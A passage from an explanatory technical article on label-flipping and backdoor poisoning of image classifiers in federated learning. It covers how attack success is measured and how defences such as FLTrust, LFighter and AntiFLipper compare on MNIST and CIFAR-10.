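Some images are ambiguous. Let *r* be the probability that an image really shows a 1, and 1 − *r* the probability that it shows a 7. If the attacker relabels a share *q* of the 7s as 1s, the expected share of 1 labels for such an image is *r* + *q*(1 − *r*), a special case of a formula in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. The prediction changes when this share passes one half, which happens at *q* = 50% for a clear 7 (*r* = 0), 37.5% when *r* is 0.2, and about 17% when *r* is 0.4. Predictions for ambiguous images change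 first, so errors rise gradually instead of all at once. Few MNIST digits are that unclear, so the gradual rise should be short. Tolpegin and colleagues found no clear pattern of lookalike pairs being more vulnerable on harder datasets, although their ambiguity would be expected to have that effect. Ambiguous images may be too few to outweigh the other differences between classes.

### When training has not settled

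The majority rule describes where training ends up if it runs long enough. The attackers in *Federated Art Chase* relabelled 64.3% of the circles but reached an ASR of only 12.6%, probably in part because training was unfinished. A majority of false labels may need a long time to overturn what a model has already learned.

Federated training may never settle if the server picks different clients each round, because each round has its own value of *q*. In the setup of Tolpegin and colleagues, where five of the 50 clients are malicious and each round uses five clients, a random draw picks three or more malicious clients about once in 210 rounds. If the data are IID, most of the source-class labels in such a round are false, even though only a tenth are false overall. A run of 200 rounds has a 62% chance of including at least one such round.

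Attackers don't necessarily need a majority in a round to do damage, either. The error signal may explain why source-class recall in those experiments depended so heavily on the last round. When a model gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, a correctly labelled example produces a signal of 0.01 at that output and a flipped one produces 0.99, so honest clients hardly change the model while a single attacker changes it a lot. As the model becomes less confident, the honest clients' influence grows and eventually balances the attack, but a test straight after the attacker's round can take place before that happens.

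### How the type of model matters

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that flipping 20% of the MNIST training labels lowered accuracy by about 7 points for logistic regression, about 5 for a linear support vector machine and less than 1 for a random forest.

The random forest's advantage is expected, because its trees vote. A single decision tree, grown until it fits every training label, reproduces the flipped labels much as a memorising network does. But different trees make different mistakes, so if each has a 20% chance of misclassifying an image, a vote among 100 of them will nearly always be correct. Nakkiran and Bansal found that random forests and other ensembles came much closer to the majority answer than the individual models inside them. By the same reasoning, a forest should fail badly once most of the labels on a class are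 false, because most of the trees will then be wrong on the same images.

Under the majority rule, logistic regression (the softmax classifier) should have lost almost no accuracy, because the false labels were far too few to outvote the correct ones. It probably lost more because the training set was small. The experiment used 8,000 images, barely more than the model's 7,840 weights, so the model could easily fit individual false labels.

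The experimenters picked images at random and gave each a random wrong label, so this comparison doesn't show how a forest would do against targeted flips. It also used one random seed and 2,000 test images, so small differences mean little. For example, the forest lost less accuracy with 10% of the labels flipped than with 5%, but the difference was only four test images.

The forest was not robust to every kind of poisoning. When the same experimenters added a backdoor triggered by a white square, the forest classified every triggered MNIST test image as the attacker's digit, even with only 5% of the training images poisoned. The majority rule also explains this result. Every training image with the square carried the attacker's label, so *q* was 100% among those images and the trees saw no competing label for them.

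### Random flips and chosen poison

An attacker who can choose which examples to poison, or alter the images, should be able to change the model's predictions more with fewer poisoned examples. In a softmax classifier, each example changes a weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the brightness of the corresponding pixel. The label determines whether the weights for each digit increase or decrease, but which weights change, and how strongly, depends on the image.

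For the 2017 attack meant to make a classifier read 8s as 3s, the researchers copied 3s and 8s, swapped their labels and then optimised the pixels. Adding up to 40 of these images to 1,000 training images raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%. The added images were less than 4% of the total, but that share understates the attack because the training set had only about 100 genuine 8s. Even so, 40 plain mislabelled 8s would have been less than a third of all the 8s, too few to change the prediction under the majority rule. In a related test that aimed to raise errors on all ten digits, optimised images did much more damage than random label flips.

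*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* assumes that the attacker has the victim's training data and can repeatedly work out how training would respond to a change in an image. In a small trial with three digits and ten poisoned images, the attack raised the error rate of logistic regression, a simple model, from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for random flips. The attack barely affected a convolutional network, and poisoned images made for the logistic regression model had no effect on the network.

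Optimised images can also be easy to detect. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, note that earlier methods often produced points so unlike genuine data that a filter could remove them. They built a generator that balances damage against resemblance to real examples. On an artificial problem with two partly overlapping classes, the poison moved into the region of overlap as they gave more weight to damage, and moved away again when they dropped the requirement to look genuine. The move into the overlap fits the calculation above, where ambiguous examples need the fewest false labels. Their attacker, too, knows everything about the target, an assumption they call unrealistic in most practical cases.

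*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who can change labels but not images. At each training step, the attacker receives some of the examples and chooses which labels to flip so that the model's update moves as far as possible from the direction correct labels would give. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacker's flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones. This held for softmax classifiers, for which the method was derived, and also for a small neural network. For a given number of flips, the attack was more effective when the attacker could choose among many examples than when the attacker could flip most of a small group.

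In the two-class experiments, flipping up to 25% of the labels at each step could make the model no more accurate than guessing. If the classes are balanced and every flip goes the same way, 25% of all labels is half of one class, so even random flips would leave that class with as many wrong labels as right ones. The advantage of choosing which labels to flip is therefore clearer when fewer labels can be flipped.

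The attacker in these experiments sees the model's current parameters and gradients at every step and can make a new choice each time. Someone who mislabels a fixed dataset once can do much less. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker without this access could train a substitute model to guess which flips would work, probably with less success. They also scaled every image to the same overall length, and note that the gap between chosen and random flips can shrink without this step. Their MNIST attack aimed to lower accuracy in general, so it doesn't directly measure how much better an attacker could do at making the model read 7s as 1s.

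## Computing and reading the scores

To score a 7-to-1 flip, an experimenter trains one model on the flipped labels and another on the correct ones, then runs both on the same correctly labelled test images. Experimenters usually summarize the result with four fractions: clean accuracy, source-class recall, the attack success rate (ASR) and the background rate. A reader who sees only one of them can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

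### Four scores from one table of counts

A confusion matrix counts test images by true digit and predicted digit. The example below uses invented counts for 500 test images and a classifier that only has to tell 1s, 7s and 9s apart. It has one set of columns for each model.

| True digit | Test images | No attack: predicted 1 | No attack: predicted 7 | No attack: predicted 9 | Attack: predicted 1 | Attack: predicted 7 | Attack: predicted 9 |
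|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 197 | 2 | 1 | 198 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 100 | 2 | 94 | 4 | 42 | 53 | 5 |
| 9 | 200 | 1 | 5 | 194 | 2 | 4 | 194 |

Write *n*<sub>ij</sub> for the number of images of digit *i* that the model classifies as *j*, *n*<sub>i</sub> for the number of images of digit *i*, and *N* for the size of the test set. For a flip from 7 to 1,

clean accuracy = (*n*<sub>11</sub> + *n*<sub>77</sub> + *n*<sub>99</sub>) / *N*

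source-class recall = *n*<sub>77</sub> / *n*<sub>7</sub>

ASR = *n*<sub>71</sub> / *n*<sub>7</sub>.

The background rate is the last formula applied to the model trained without an attack.

The attacked model gets 198 + 53 + 194 = 445 of the 500 images right, so its clean accuracy is 89%. Its source-class recall is 53% (53/100) and its ASR is 42% (42/100). The model trained without an attack has 97% accuracy, 94% recall and a 2% background rate.

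A model classifies each 7 correctly, as a 1, or as something else, so recall, ASR and the share of other errors add up to 100% (here 53, 42 and 5). In the example, recall fell by 41 points. The ASR rose by 40 points, and the remaining point came from one more 7 classified as a 9. Some papers report the loss of recall and others report the ASR. The two are nearly equal when the share of other errors stays about the same, as it did in the FoolsGold experiment.

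None of the four scores measures the harm to the target class, 1. The attacked model recognises 1s slightly better than before, but it now predicts 1 for 242 images, and only 198 of them are 1s. The precision for 1, meaning the share of predicted 1s that are right, has dropped from 98.5% to 82%. Someone who relies on the model's answers may notice the false 1s before noticing that it predicts too few 7s.

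### The link between accuracy and ASR

Source-class images are part of the clean test set, so a label flip that works must lower clean accuracy. Overall accuracy is an average of the recall for each class, weighted by the class's share of the test images. If *s* is the source class's share and the attack leaves the other classes alone, then

loss of accuracy = *s* × loss of source-class recall.

In the example, 7s make up 20% of the test set and their recall falls by 41 points, which lowers overall accuracy by 8.2 points. Gains on the 1s add back 0.2 points, so accuracy falls 8 points, from 97% to 89%.

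Of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, 1,028 (10.28%) are 7s. If the background rate is close to zero, an ASR of 50% lowers recall by about 50 points and accuracy by about 5.1. The formula was also close in Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch experiment, where it predicts a loss of 9.8 points for the fully successful flip and they measured 9.7.

Recall can't fall below zero, so accuracy can fall by at most *s* times the original recall, which is itself at most *s*. On MNIST, a flip from 7 to 1 can lower accuracy by at most 10.28 points. For a class with 1% of the test images, the limit is one point, and an attack with an ASR of 50% lowers accuracy by half a point. An accuracy of 95% measured on 2,000 images has a margin of error of about one point, so that attack would probably go unnoticed. Tolpegin and colleagues make the same observation about datasets with 100 classes or more.

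The bound assumes that the other classes don't change, but they often improve a little, which hides some of the damage. When Tolpegin and colleagues made 10% of the clients relabel dogs as cats, recall fell by 6.1 points for dogs but rose by 3.0 for cats, and the other eight classes together changed by 0.2. Each class has a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so overall accuracy fell by only about 0.3 points. With 40% of the clients malicious, recall for dogs fell from 69.2% to zero. If the other classes hadn't changed, overall accuracy would have fallen by 6.9 points, but it fell by only 3.9, from 78.3% to 74.4%, probably because a model that hardly ever predicts "dog" also stops mistaking cats for dogs.

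A reader can use the formula in reverse to check published results. If a paper reports an ASR of 98% for a 7-to-1 flip on the full MNIST test set, accuracy can't be above 89.9%. A higher accuracy would mean that the two scores came from different images or different models.

### Why a backdoor's ASR is a different quantity

A model with a backdoor can have an ASR of 98% and an accuracy of 99%. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) reports these figures for MNIST with 20% of clients malicious and ordinary averaging at the server. To measure a backdoor's ASR, the experimenter adds the trigger to test images and counts how many the model assigns to the attacker's class. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) explains that this count leaves out images that already belonged to that class, and that clean accuracy is measured on images without the trigger.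 A high ASR therefore need not lower accuracy, because the errors it counts occur on images that the clean test set doesn't contain.

*BadNets* (2017), an early demonstration of backdoors, tested all 90 ordered pairs of MNIST digits with a one-pixel trigger. In every case, at least 99.9% of the triggered images got the attacker's label, while the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 points and sometimes fell. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran backdoor and label-flipping attacks on the same model. Their strongest backdoor reached an ASR of 54.7% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, whereas a label flip with that ASR would have lowered it by more than five points.

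The two kinds of ASR are also measured on different images. An ASR of 30% for a label flip applies to ordinary 7s, while an ASR of 99% for a backdoor applies only to triggered images. Which attack is worse depends on how often the attacker can get a triggered image in front of the model, which neither score measures.

Papers nevertheless report ASRs for label flipping and backdoors side by side. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of 15 poisoning attacks and 17 defences in federated learning, lists average ASRs on MNIST of 26.6% for label flipping and 73.3% for the BadNets backdoor. It also scores each attack by adding its ASR to the ratio of accuracy under attack to accuracy without an attack. A perfect backdoor would score 2, while a 7-to-1 flip that succeeded every time would score about 1.9 because misclassifying every 7 lowers accuracy. The difference is small, but the score still treats the two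 kinds of ASR as the same quantity.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss this kind of mistake in tests of generative AI. They liken it to a medical trial that compares the three-year survival rate under one treatment with the two-year rate under another. Adding more patients or more test images doesn't make such comparisons valid. Two ASRs are comparable if they refer to the same kind of error on the same kind of image and the experiments measured them properly.

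### How each score misleads alone

A high ASR may be mostly background. The CIFAR-10 model that Tolpegin and colleagues trained without an attack already classified 20% of dogs as cats, but only 1.6% of airplanes as birds. If a flip produced an ASR of 25% for each pair, it would have added 5 percentage points for dogs and more than 23 for airplanes. MNIST models usually have low background rates, although weak ones may not. Newman, Kilmer and Horesh (2017), in *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions*, describe a simple classifier that got 88.5% of the MNIST test images right. It misclassified 17% of the 3s, most often as 8s, so its background rate for a 3-to-8 flip must have been between 2% and 17%. A report should therefore give the ASR alongside the background rate for the same pair, model and training procedure.

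A low ASR may come from a model that no longer works. If a model classifies every 7 as a 9, the ASR for a 7-to-1 flip is zero, but so is its recall on 7s. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) tested a defence that had an ASR of 0% and poor accuracy. Tusar and Sazid (2026) found something similar with backdoors in network intrusion detectors, in *When Does Trust Help?*. On one dataset, the undefended model had an ASR of 33%, while the defended ones were close to 100%. In their view, the undefended model was a weaker classifier overall, so it had not learned the trigger well either.

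For label flips, source-class recall is enough to identify such a model. For backdoors, the equivalent is robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still assigns to their true class. *BackdoorBench* (2024) plots it against the ASR. If the two add up to much less than 100%, the defence has stopped the attacker's error without restoring the right answer.

High overall accuracy can hide the loss of an entire class. The CIFAR-10 model with 74.4% accuracy and zero recall for dogs would look only slightly worse than the original if judged by accuracy alone. The problem gets worse when classes differ in size. In one of the datasets Tusar and Sazid used, 96% of the network traffic is harmless and the rest falls into nine kinds of attack, so a program that labelled everything harmless would be 96% accurate.

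Balanced accuracy avoids this by taking the plain average of the recalls:

balanced accuracy = (*R*<sub>1</sub> + … + *R*<sub>K</sub>) / *K*,

where *R*<sub>i</sub> is the recall for class *i* and *K* is the number of classes. The program that labels everything harmless gets 10%. If a flip wipes out one class in ten, balanced accuracy falls by up to ten points even when the class has 1% of the images. Tusar and Sazid report it together with macro-F1, which averages a combination of precision and recall over the classes and so also picks up damage to the target class. On another of their datasets, a defended model had an accuracy of 92.4% but a balanced accuracy of only 67.9%.

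Balanced accuracy has its own weakness, because a tiny class counts as much as a large one. The rarest attack in the mostly harmless dataset has five examples. If all five were in the test set, changing the prediction for one of them could move balanced accuracy by two points.

### Sampling error

An ASR is a proportion measured on a limited number of images, and a different set of 7s would give a slightly different one. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, a reconstruction of how MNIST was made, use the standard formula for error rates. If a share *p* of *n* independent images shows the error, the 95% confidence interval is about

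*p* ± 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The sample size for an ASR is the number of source-class images, about a tenth of the MNIST test set. The table uses the more exact multiplier 1.96. When there are no successes, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero, so the top row instead shows the highest rate that would still produce no successes 5% of the time.

| Measured ASR | 95% interval with 1,028 images | 95% interval with 50 images |
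|---|---|---|
| 0% | up to 0.3% | up to 5.8% |
| 10% | 8.2% to 11.8% | 1.7% to 18.3% |
| 50% | 46.9% to 53.1% | 36.1% to 63.9% |

Attacks on rare classes are hard to measure. They barely change overall accuracy, and the attack success rate (ASR) is imprecise because it is computed from so few images. A class that makes up 1% of a 5,000-image test set has only 50 images, and an ASR of 0% on 50 images is compatible with a true rate of 5%.

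The intervals also assume that the images are independent. Yadav and Bottou traced 4,999 of the 10,000 MNIST test images to 48 writers. This didn't worry them much, because these digits are unusually neat and contribute few of the errors that a normal model makes. But a successful label-flipping attack can make a model read neat 7s as 1s as easily as untidy 7s. If one person's 7s tend to be misread together, the true uncertainty about new writers is larger than the formula gives. Yadav and Bottou also reconstructed the 50,000 test digits that MNIST's makers had left out. Adding them gives around 6,000 test images of 7s, which would narrow the interval at an ASR of 50% from about 3 points either way to 1.3.

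Two models tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than by checking whether their separate intervals overlap. Yadav and Bottou count the images that only the first model gets wrong, *a*, and those that only the second gets wrong, *b*. The first is worse with 95% confidence if *a* − *b* is at least 1.7 × √(*a* + *b*). Suppose two attacked models classify 514 and 483 of the 1,028 test 7s as 1s, for ASRs of 50% and 47%. Their intervals overlap, but if the first model alone misclassified 45 of those 7s as 1s and the second alone misclassified 14, the difference of 31 is well above the required 13.

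An experimenter who runs many tests should expect some extreme results by chance. If all 90 MNIST flips had a true ASR of 10%, the highest of the 90 measured values would typically be a little over 12%, even though that pair would be no more vulnerable than the others.

### Variation between runs and rounds

Each of these intervals describes one trained model and leaves out the variation between runs, which is often much larger and doesn't shrink with more test images. If the runs' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for their mean extends about 25 points either way with three runs, 12 with five and 7 with ten.

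Tusar and Sazid found that averages over three runs can be unreliable. In their most uneven division of the data, one defence had a mean ASR of 36% over three random seeds. Adding three more seeds raised the mean to 48%, with a standard deviation of 31 points, so even the six-run average is uncertain by more than 30 points in either direction. On another dataset, a large gap between two defences was no longer statistically significant after they increased the number of seeds from three to six.

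The first defence and a rival used the same six seeds, so their results can be compared run by run. The first had a mean ASR of 48% and the rival had 86%. A paired *t*-test gave a *p*-value of 0.008, but a test that uses only the ranks of the differences gave 0.06. The first defence is probably better here, but six runs are too few to be sure.

Averaging scores over the last ten rounds, as Jebreel and colleagues do, makes the result depend less on who took part in the final round, but the average is misleading if the attack's ASR is still rising. In the sketch experiment, one backdoor's ASR rose from 27.3% to 31.3% over the last ten rounds, so an average would have understated the final model's ASR by about two points.

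Jebreel and colleagues also report the coefficient of variation of source-class recall, which is its standard deviation across rounds divided by its mean. If recall alternates between 90% and 50%, the mean is 70%, the standard deviation is 20 points and the coefficient is 0.29. The coefficient is useful only alongside the mean, because a model stuck at 10% recall would score zero, the best possible value, and the coefficient is undefined if recall is zero throughout.

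### The minimum to report

A report on a single flip should give at least the following:

- the number of source-class test images, and how many of them each model (with and without the attack) classifies correctly, as the target class, and as anything else;
- the clean accuracy of both models, and the recall for every class, or balanced accuracy if there are too many classes to list;
- the number of runs, what changed between them, and the mean and standard deviation of each score;
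- the round or rounds that the scores come from, with a plot of the ASR over time if it was still changing when training stopped.

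## Judging a defence by how it handles flipped digits

To test a defence, an experimenter repeats an attack with the defence switched on and compares the scores with those of the undefended model. Many defences also discard some of the honest clients' updates, so the experimenter needs one more run, with the defence but no attackers, to measure how much the defence itself lowers the scores. Many published defences do well in this test on MNIST and much worse on other data because of how they distinguish bad updates from good ones.

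### How servers pick out bad updates

The median and the trimmed mean handle each weight of the model separately. Suppose ten clients, three of them malicious, send these changes for one weight:

−2.1, −2.0, −1.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3

The seven honest clients average 1.0, but all ten values average 0.1, so the attackers have cancelled most of the honest clients' contribution. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, is 0.9. A trimmed mean drops the *m* lowest and *m* highest values and averages the rest. With *m* = 3, that leaves 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, which also average 0.9. The server has to choose *m*, so it needs some idea of how many attackers there are.

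Both rules rely on honest clients roughly agreeing. If only one client in ten has any 7s, its changes to the weights for 7 will be the extreme ones, and both rules will throw them away.

Krum compares whole updates. Suppose there are *n* clients and the server expects up to *f* of them to be malicious. For each update, Krum finds the *n* − *f* − 2 closest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them, then keeps the update with the lowest total. With ten clients and three attackers, each total covers five neighbours. An honest update has six other honest updates near it, but a malicious one has only two other malicious updates near it, so its total must include at least three long distances. With 20 clients, Krum can tolerate at most eight attackers. Multi-Krum, a common variant, averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.

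Fung and colleagues introduced FoolsGold, a defence that treats clients as suspect when their updates are too similar. Sybils all pursue the same aim, so their updates should resemble each other more than those of honest clients do. The server adds up each client's past updates, compares the directions of these totals in the output layer, and gives less weight to clients whose totals point nearly the same way. The server doesn't need to know the number of attackers, but the defence relies on honest clients having different data.

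FLTrust requires the server to hold a small set of correctly labelled examples. In each round, the server trains a copy of the model on them and compares the direction of its own update with each client's. It ignores updates that point away from its own, rescales the others to the same length, and gives more weight to those closest to its own direction. Perifanis and Pavlidis tried this on their sketches with 1,000 labelled images at the server. In the run where three attackers had relabelled 64.3% of the circles, FLTrust cut the ASR from 12.6% to 0.8%, close to the background rate of 0.6%. The attackers' share of the combined update fell from 34.3% to about 19%. When all ten clients were malicious, FLTrust only slowed the attack, and the ASR ended at 97.8%. Every client kept a positive trust score even in that run, because most of each attacker's labels were correct.

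The defence that Jebreel and colleagues proposed, which later papers call LFighter, looks only at the part of the update where a label flip shows most. An honest client's 7s and an attacker's relabelled 7s push the scores for 7 and 1 in opposite directions, while the two kinds of client agree about the other eight digits. The server therefore does the following in each round:

1. It extracts the changes to the output layer from every client's update.
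2. It adds up the size of the changes at each output over all clients, and takes the two outputs with the largest totals as the likely source and target classes.
3. It sorts the clients into two clusters according to their changes at those two outputs.
4. It scores each cluster by its size and by how widely its members' directions differ, and discards the one with the lower score, which is usually the smaller or more tightly packed one.
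5. It averages the remaining updates as usual.

The method doesn't require knowledge of the source class or the number of attackers, but it discards a cluster in every round, even when all the clients are honest. This does little harm if the clients have similar data, since the remaining ones can supply the same information. When each client has only one digit, the server uses a different clustering procedure that allows any number of clusters, and looks for two clusters whose largest change is at the same output. It treats the smaller one as the attackers.

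### From digits to photographs

Jebreel and colleagues compared these defences, apart from FLTrust, on flips from 7 to 1. They divided MNIST among 100 clients and trained a convolutional network with about 22,000 parameters for 200 rounds. They varied the share of malicious clients from 0% to 50%.

When the data were IID, plain averaging already did well. The median, the trimmed mean, multi-Krum and the new defence worked with up to 40% of the clients malicious. At 50%, only multi-Krum and the new defence still worked. FoolsGold failed as soon as there were any attackers, with an ASR close to 100%. The honest clients' updates were so similar that FoolsGold penalised them and let some of the attackers' updates through.

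Plain averaging probably did well because the model learns the majority label, and when 40% of clients are malicious and the data is IID, only about 40% of the 7s are mislabelled. A defence can't improve much on that result. The defences did make training steadier. With 40% of clients malicious, the coefficient of variation of recall on 7s was 0.31 for plain averaging and 0.11 for multi-Krum, which matches plain averaging without an attack.

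The ranking of the defences changed when each client had only one digit. Ten clients had 7s and ten had 1s. The median usually had an ASR of zero, but its accuracy was poor because it discarded most of what the clients had learned. FoolsGold also did badly, because the ten honest clients with the same digit looked like ten sybils. Fung and colleagues avoided this problem in their small experiment by giving each digit to a single honest client.

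The CIFAR-10 experiments used 20 clients and a network with about 11 million parameters, and the attackers relabelled dogs as cats. With IID data, the median, the trimmed mean and multi-Krum got steadily worse as the number of attackers increased. FoolsGold, which had come last on IID digits, was one of only two defences that worked. Photographs vary more than digits, so the honest clients' updates differed enough for FoolsGold to recognise the attackers by how similar their updates were to one another. FoolsGold failed again when the photographs were unevenly divided among clients, and only the new defence worked. When the attackers relabelled positive film reviews as negative, FoolsGold and the new defence performed almost equally.

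Someone who chose a defence from the IID digit results would have kept multi-Krum and rejected FoolsGold, which was the wrong choice for IID photographs. The comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from the larger model, because the data, number of clients and training settings also changed.

### Why bad updates stand out on digits

A smaller experiment by Jebreel and colleagues gives some direct evidence about model size. They had one client train the large CIFAR-10 network on its own data, first with correct labels and then with its cat images relabelled as dogs, and compared the two updates.

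| Part of the update | Length, correct labels | Length, flipped labels | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.4° |
| Output layer | 72.9 | 100.2 | 69° |
| Weights for the cat and dog outputs | 23.4 | 64.4 | 115° |

The two updates point in largely opposite directions at the cat and dog outputs, but are almost identical as a whole. This is because the output layer of this type of network has only 5,130 weights, less than 0.05% of the total, and the earlier layers learn features such as edges and textures that are useful for every class. In a softmax classifier, all the weights belong to the output layer, so the effect of a flip is visible in the update as a whole.

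Suppose honest updates differ from each other by random noise of the same size in each of *d* weights. The squared distance between two of them then varies from pair to pair by an amount proportional to √*d*, so a flip that adds a fixed amount to the squared distance becomes harder to notice as *d* grows. A model with 11 million weights has 500 times as many as one with 22,000, so the flip stands out about 22 times less. Real noise isn't equal across weights, but this is why a rule that compares whole updates, such as Krum, has more trouble with large models.

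The other factor is how much honest clients differ from one another. If 600 randomly chosen digits are much like any other 600, honest updates form a tight group and even a small deviation is noticeable. Jebreel and colleagues plotted the updates from their digit experiments, in which 30 of the 100 clients were malicious. With IID data, the honest and malicious updates formed separate groups whether the plots used all the weights or only some. With moderately uneven data, the groups were harder to separate, and the weights for the source and target outputs separated them best.

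### When plain averaging does better

Very uneven data can make a defence worse than none. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, explain why with two distances. ξ is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average, and *A* is the largest distance between any poisoned client's gradient and that same average. A client that tampers with its update can make *A* arbitrarily large, but one that only flips labels can't, because the error signal at each output always lies between −1 and 1.

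If a share δ of the clients is malicious, the error left after long training is at most of the order of δ²*A*² for plain averaging and δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean. When clients have similar data, ξ is small and the trimmed mean has the better guarantee. When every client has a different class, ξ is about as large as *A*, and plain averaging has the better guarantee because the trimmed mean's bound also includes the factor 1/(1 − 2δ)². That factor is 25 when 40% of the clients are malicious. These are worst-case bounds that omit constant factors, so the trimmed mean won't necessarily do 25 times worse in practice.

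Peng and colleagues tested this with ten clients, one of which changed every label *b* to 9 − *b*. On IID digits with a softmax classifier, plain averaging was clearly less accurate than the robust rules. When each client had only one digit, plain averaging was the most accurate method for both the softmax classifier and a small neural network. In that setting, the trimmed mean failed altogether for the network, and LFighter, which did well on moderately uneven data, was less accurate than plain averaging.

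In that last setting, the malicious client had all the training images of its digit, so the model never received a correct label for it. Plain averaging could at best preserve the other nine digits. The robust rules risked losing those too, because only one client had each digit and its update looked like an outlier. The clustering that Jebreel and colleagues designed for one-digit clients has the same weakness, since it treats any client outside a cluster as suspect. Their test avoided this by giving each digit to ten clients.

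### Stronger attacks

Khan and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 50 papers on defences for federated learning. They found that roughly 30% relied on MNIST alone, about 40% used only simple attacks, such as label flipping or random noise, and about half used IID data. They argue that these choices can make a defence look robust when it isn't, and reran several defences under harder conditions to check.

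Their main tests used untargeted model poisoning rather than label flips. In the attack used most often, the malicious clients estimate the average honest update, reverse its direction and scale the result to get past the server's rule. The attackers know which rule the server uses and, in most of the tests, what the honest clients are sending. Someone who only mislabels images can do much less, so these results don't predict how a defence would handle a flip from 7 to 1.

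With federated averaging and 20% of the clients malicious, the trimmed mean lost less than 1 point of accuracy on MNIST and up to 50 points on CIFAR-10, according to the 2025 paper. *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), gives the accuracies themselves. They fell from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST (a collection of handwritten letters and digits sorted by writer), and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10, which are losses of 2, 17 and 32 points. The "50" in the later paper may therefore be the accuracy that was left, not the number of points lost. Either way, the loss was much larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

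How well a model trained on MNIST withstands label flipping depends partly on the training method. Federated averaging reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered this only to 96%. In an older experiment that Khan and colleagues cite, clients computed a single gradient per round for 2,000 rounds, and the same attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. The slower training gave attackers many more rounds to do damage.

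Uneven data also hurt the trimmed mean. Khan and colleagues divided Fashion-MNIST by a Dirichlet distribution and made the split more uneven by lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1. Without an attack, accuracy fell only from 88% to 86%. Under attack, it fell from 80% to 59%, and a stronger attack reduced it to 51%. As honest updates spread out, a malicious one can differ more from the average without being an outlier.

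FLDetector, which checks whether each client behaves consistently over time, showed the sharpest contrast between datasets. The server predicts each client's next update from its previous one and from recent changes in the shared model. It then measures how far the actual update is from the prediction and removes the group of clients with the largest average distance. FLDetector caught every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without removing any honest clients, but it caught none on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the variety among real writers, whose updates differed so much that the false ones did not stand out.

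They then designed an adaptive attack, one that takes account of the defence. Each malicious client computed the update that FLDetector would predict for it and added a change small enough to pass as normal error. On MNIST, with 20% of the clients malicious and federated averaging, FLDetector missed every attacker and removed 1% of the honest clients. When clients sent single gradients instead, it still missed every attacker and removed 45% of the honest clients. FLDetector had earlier been perfect on the same digits, so a good enough attack can expose a weak defence without harder data.

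### What the simple test is good for

A flip from 7 to 1 is still a useful first test because it can rule out a defence quickly. Perifanis and Pavlidis needed about 12 seconds for a 50-round run with ten clients, since they trained only the last layer and had computed the rest in advance. If a defence can't protect a small model from crude mislabelling under the conditions it was designed for, there is little reason to spend days testing it on a large one.

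What a defence's failure shows depends on the test conditions. FoolsGold's result on IID digits is a good reason not to use it where clients have nearly identical data, but not a reason to reject it for film reviews. Similarly, the median's poor accuracy with one digit per client doesn't count against using it on evenly divided data.

Some attackers are crude, and flipping labels is a realistic way to test a defence against them. Peng and colleagues give the example of users who mark spam as legitimate mail to corrupt an organisation's spam filter. An attack that requires knowing every honest client's update would be a less realistic test of a defence against such users.

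A defence passes the test only if it prevents an error that would otherwise have occurred. In the sketch experiment, five malicious clients out of ten had no effect on the undefended model, so any defence would have appeared to work against them. Only the run with three attackers included both an attack for FLTrust to stop and some honest clients. An experimenter should therefore increase the source-class share until plain averaging clearly fails before adding the defence.

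### Recent defences and adaptive attackers

Several recent defences specifically target label flips, including two described by Shrestha and Joshi. FLGT uses similarities between last-layer updates to find suspicious clients and scale down their contributions. FLAURA combines trust scores with outright exclusion to handle non-IID data and adaptive attacks.

In AntiFLipper, from Rahman and colleagues, every client tests the shared model on its own data before training in each round, then reports how many examples of each class it has and how many the model got right. A client with flipped labels should report low accuracy, because the model's correct answers don't match its labels. An honest client with many difficult images will also report low accuracy, so the server calculates the accuracy to expect given each client's mix of classes. If 80% of a client's images are 1s and 20% are 8s, and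 the model is right on 99% of all 1s and 90% of all 8s, the server expects 97.2%. A client that reports much lower accuracy loses trust, and the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall. The server also compares each client's last-layer update with the median of all of them. It excludes clients that repeatedly fail either check, up to 40% of the total.

Without its correction for class mix, AntiFLipper can exclude most honest clients. In tests on CIFAR-10 with no attackers but very uneven data, a version that used the raw accuracies excluded 18.3 of the 20 honest clients on average, while the corrected version excluded none.

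Rahman and colleagues compared it with other defences while 40% of the clients swapped all ten labels in pairs. The table gives mean accuracy over three runs. "Uneven" means a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1. FLTrust had 100 labelled images at the server.

| Defence | MNIST, uneven | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 49.8% | 42.1% | 44.2% |
| Median | 97.6% | 62.9% | 57.9% |
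| Multi-Krum | 98.7% | 72.9% | 60.8% |
| LFighter | 98.5% | 73.2% | 59.0% |
| FLTrust | 97.2% | 63.1% | 69.2% |
| AntiFLipper | 98.7% | 73.3% | 72.0% |

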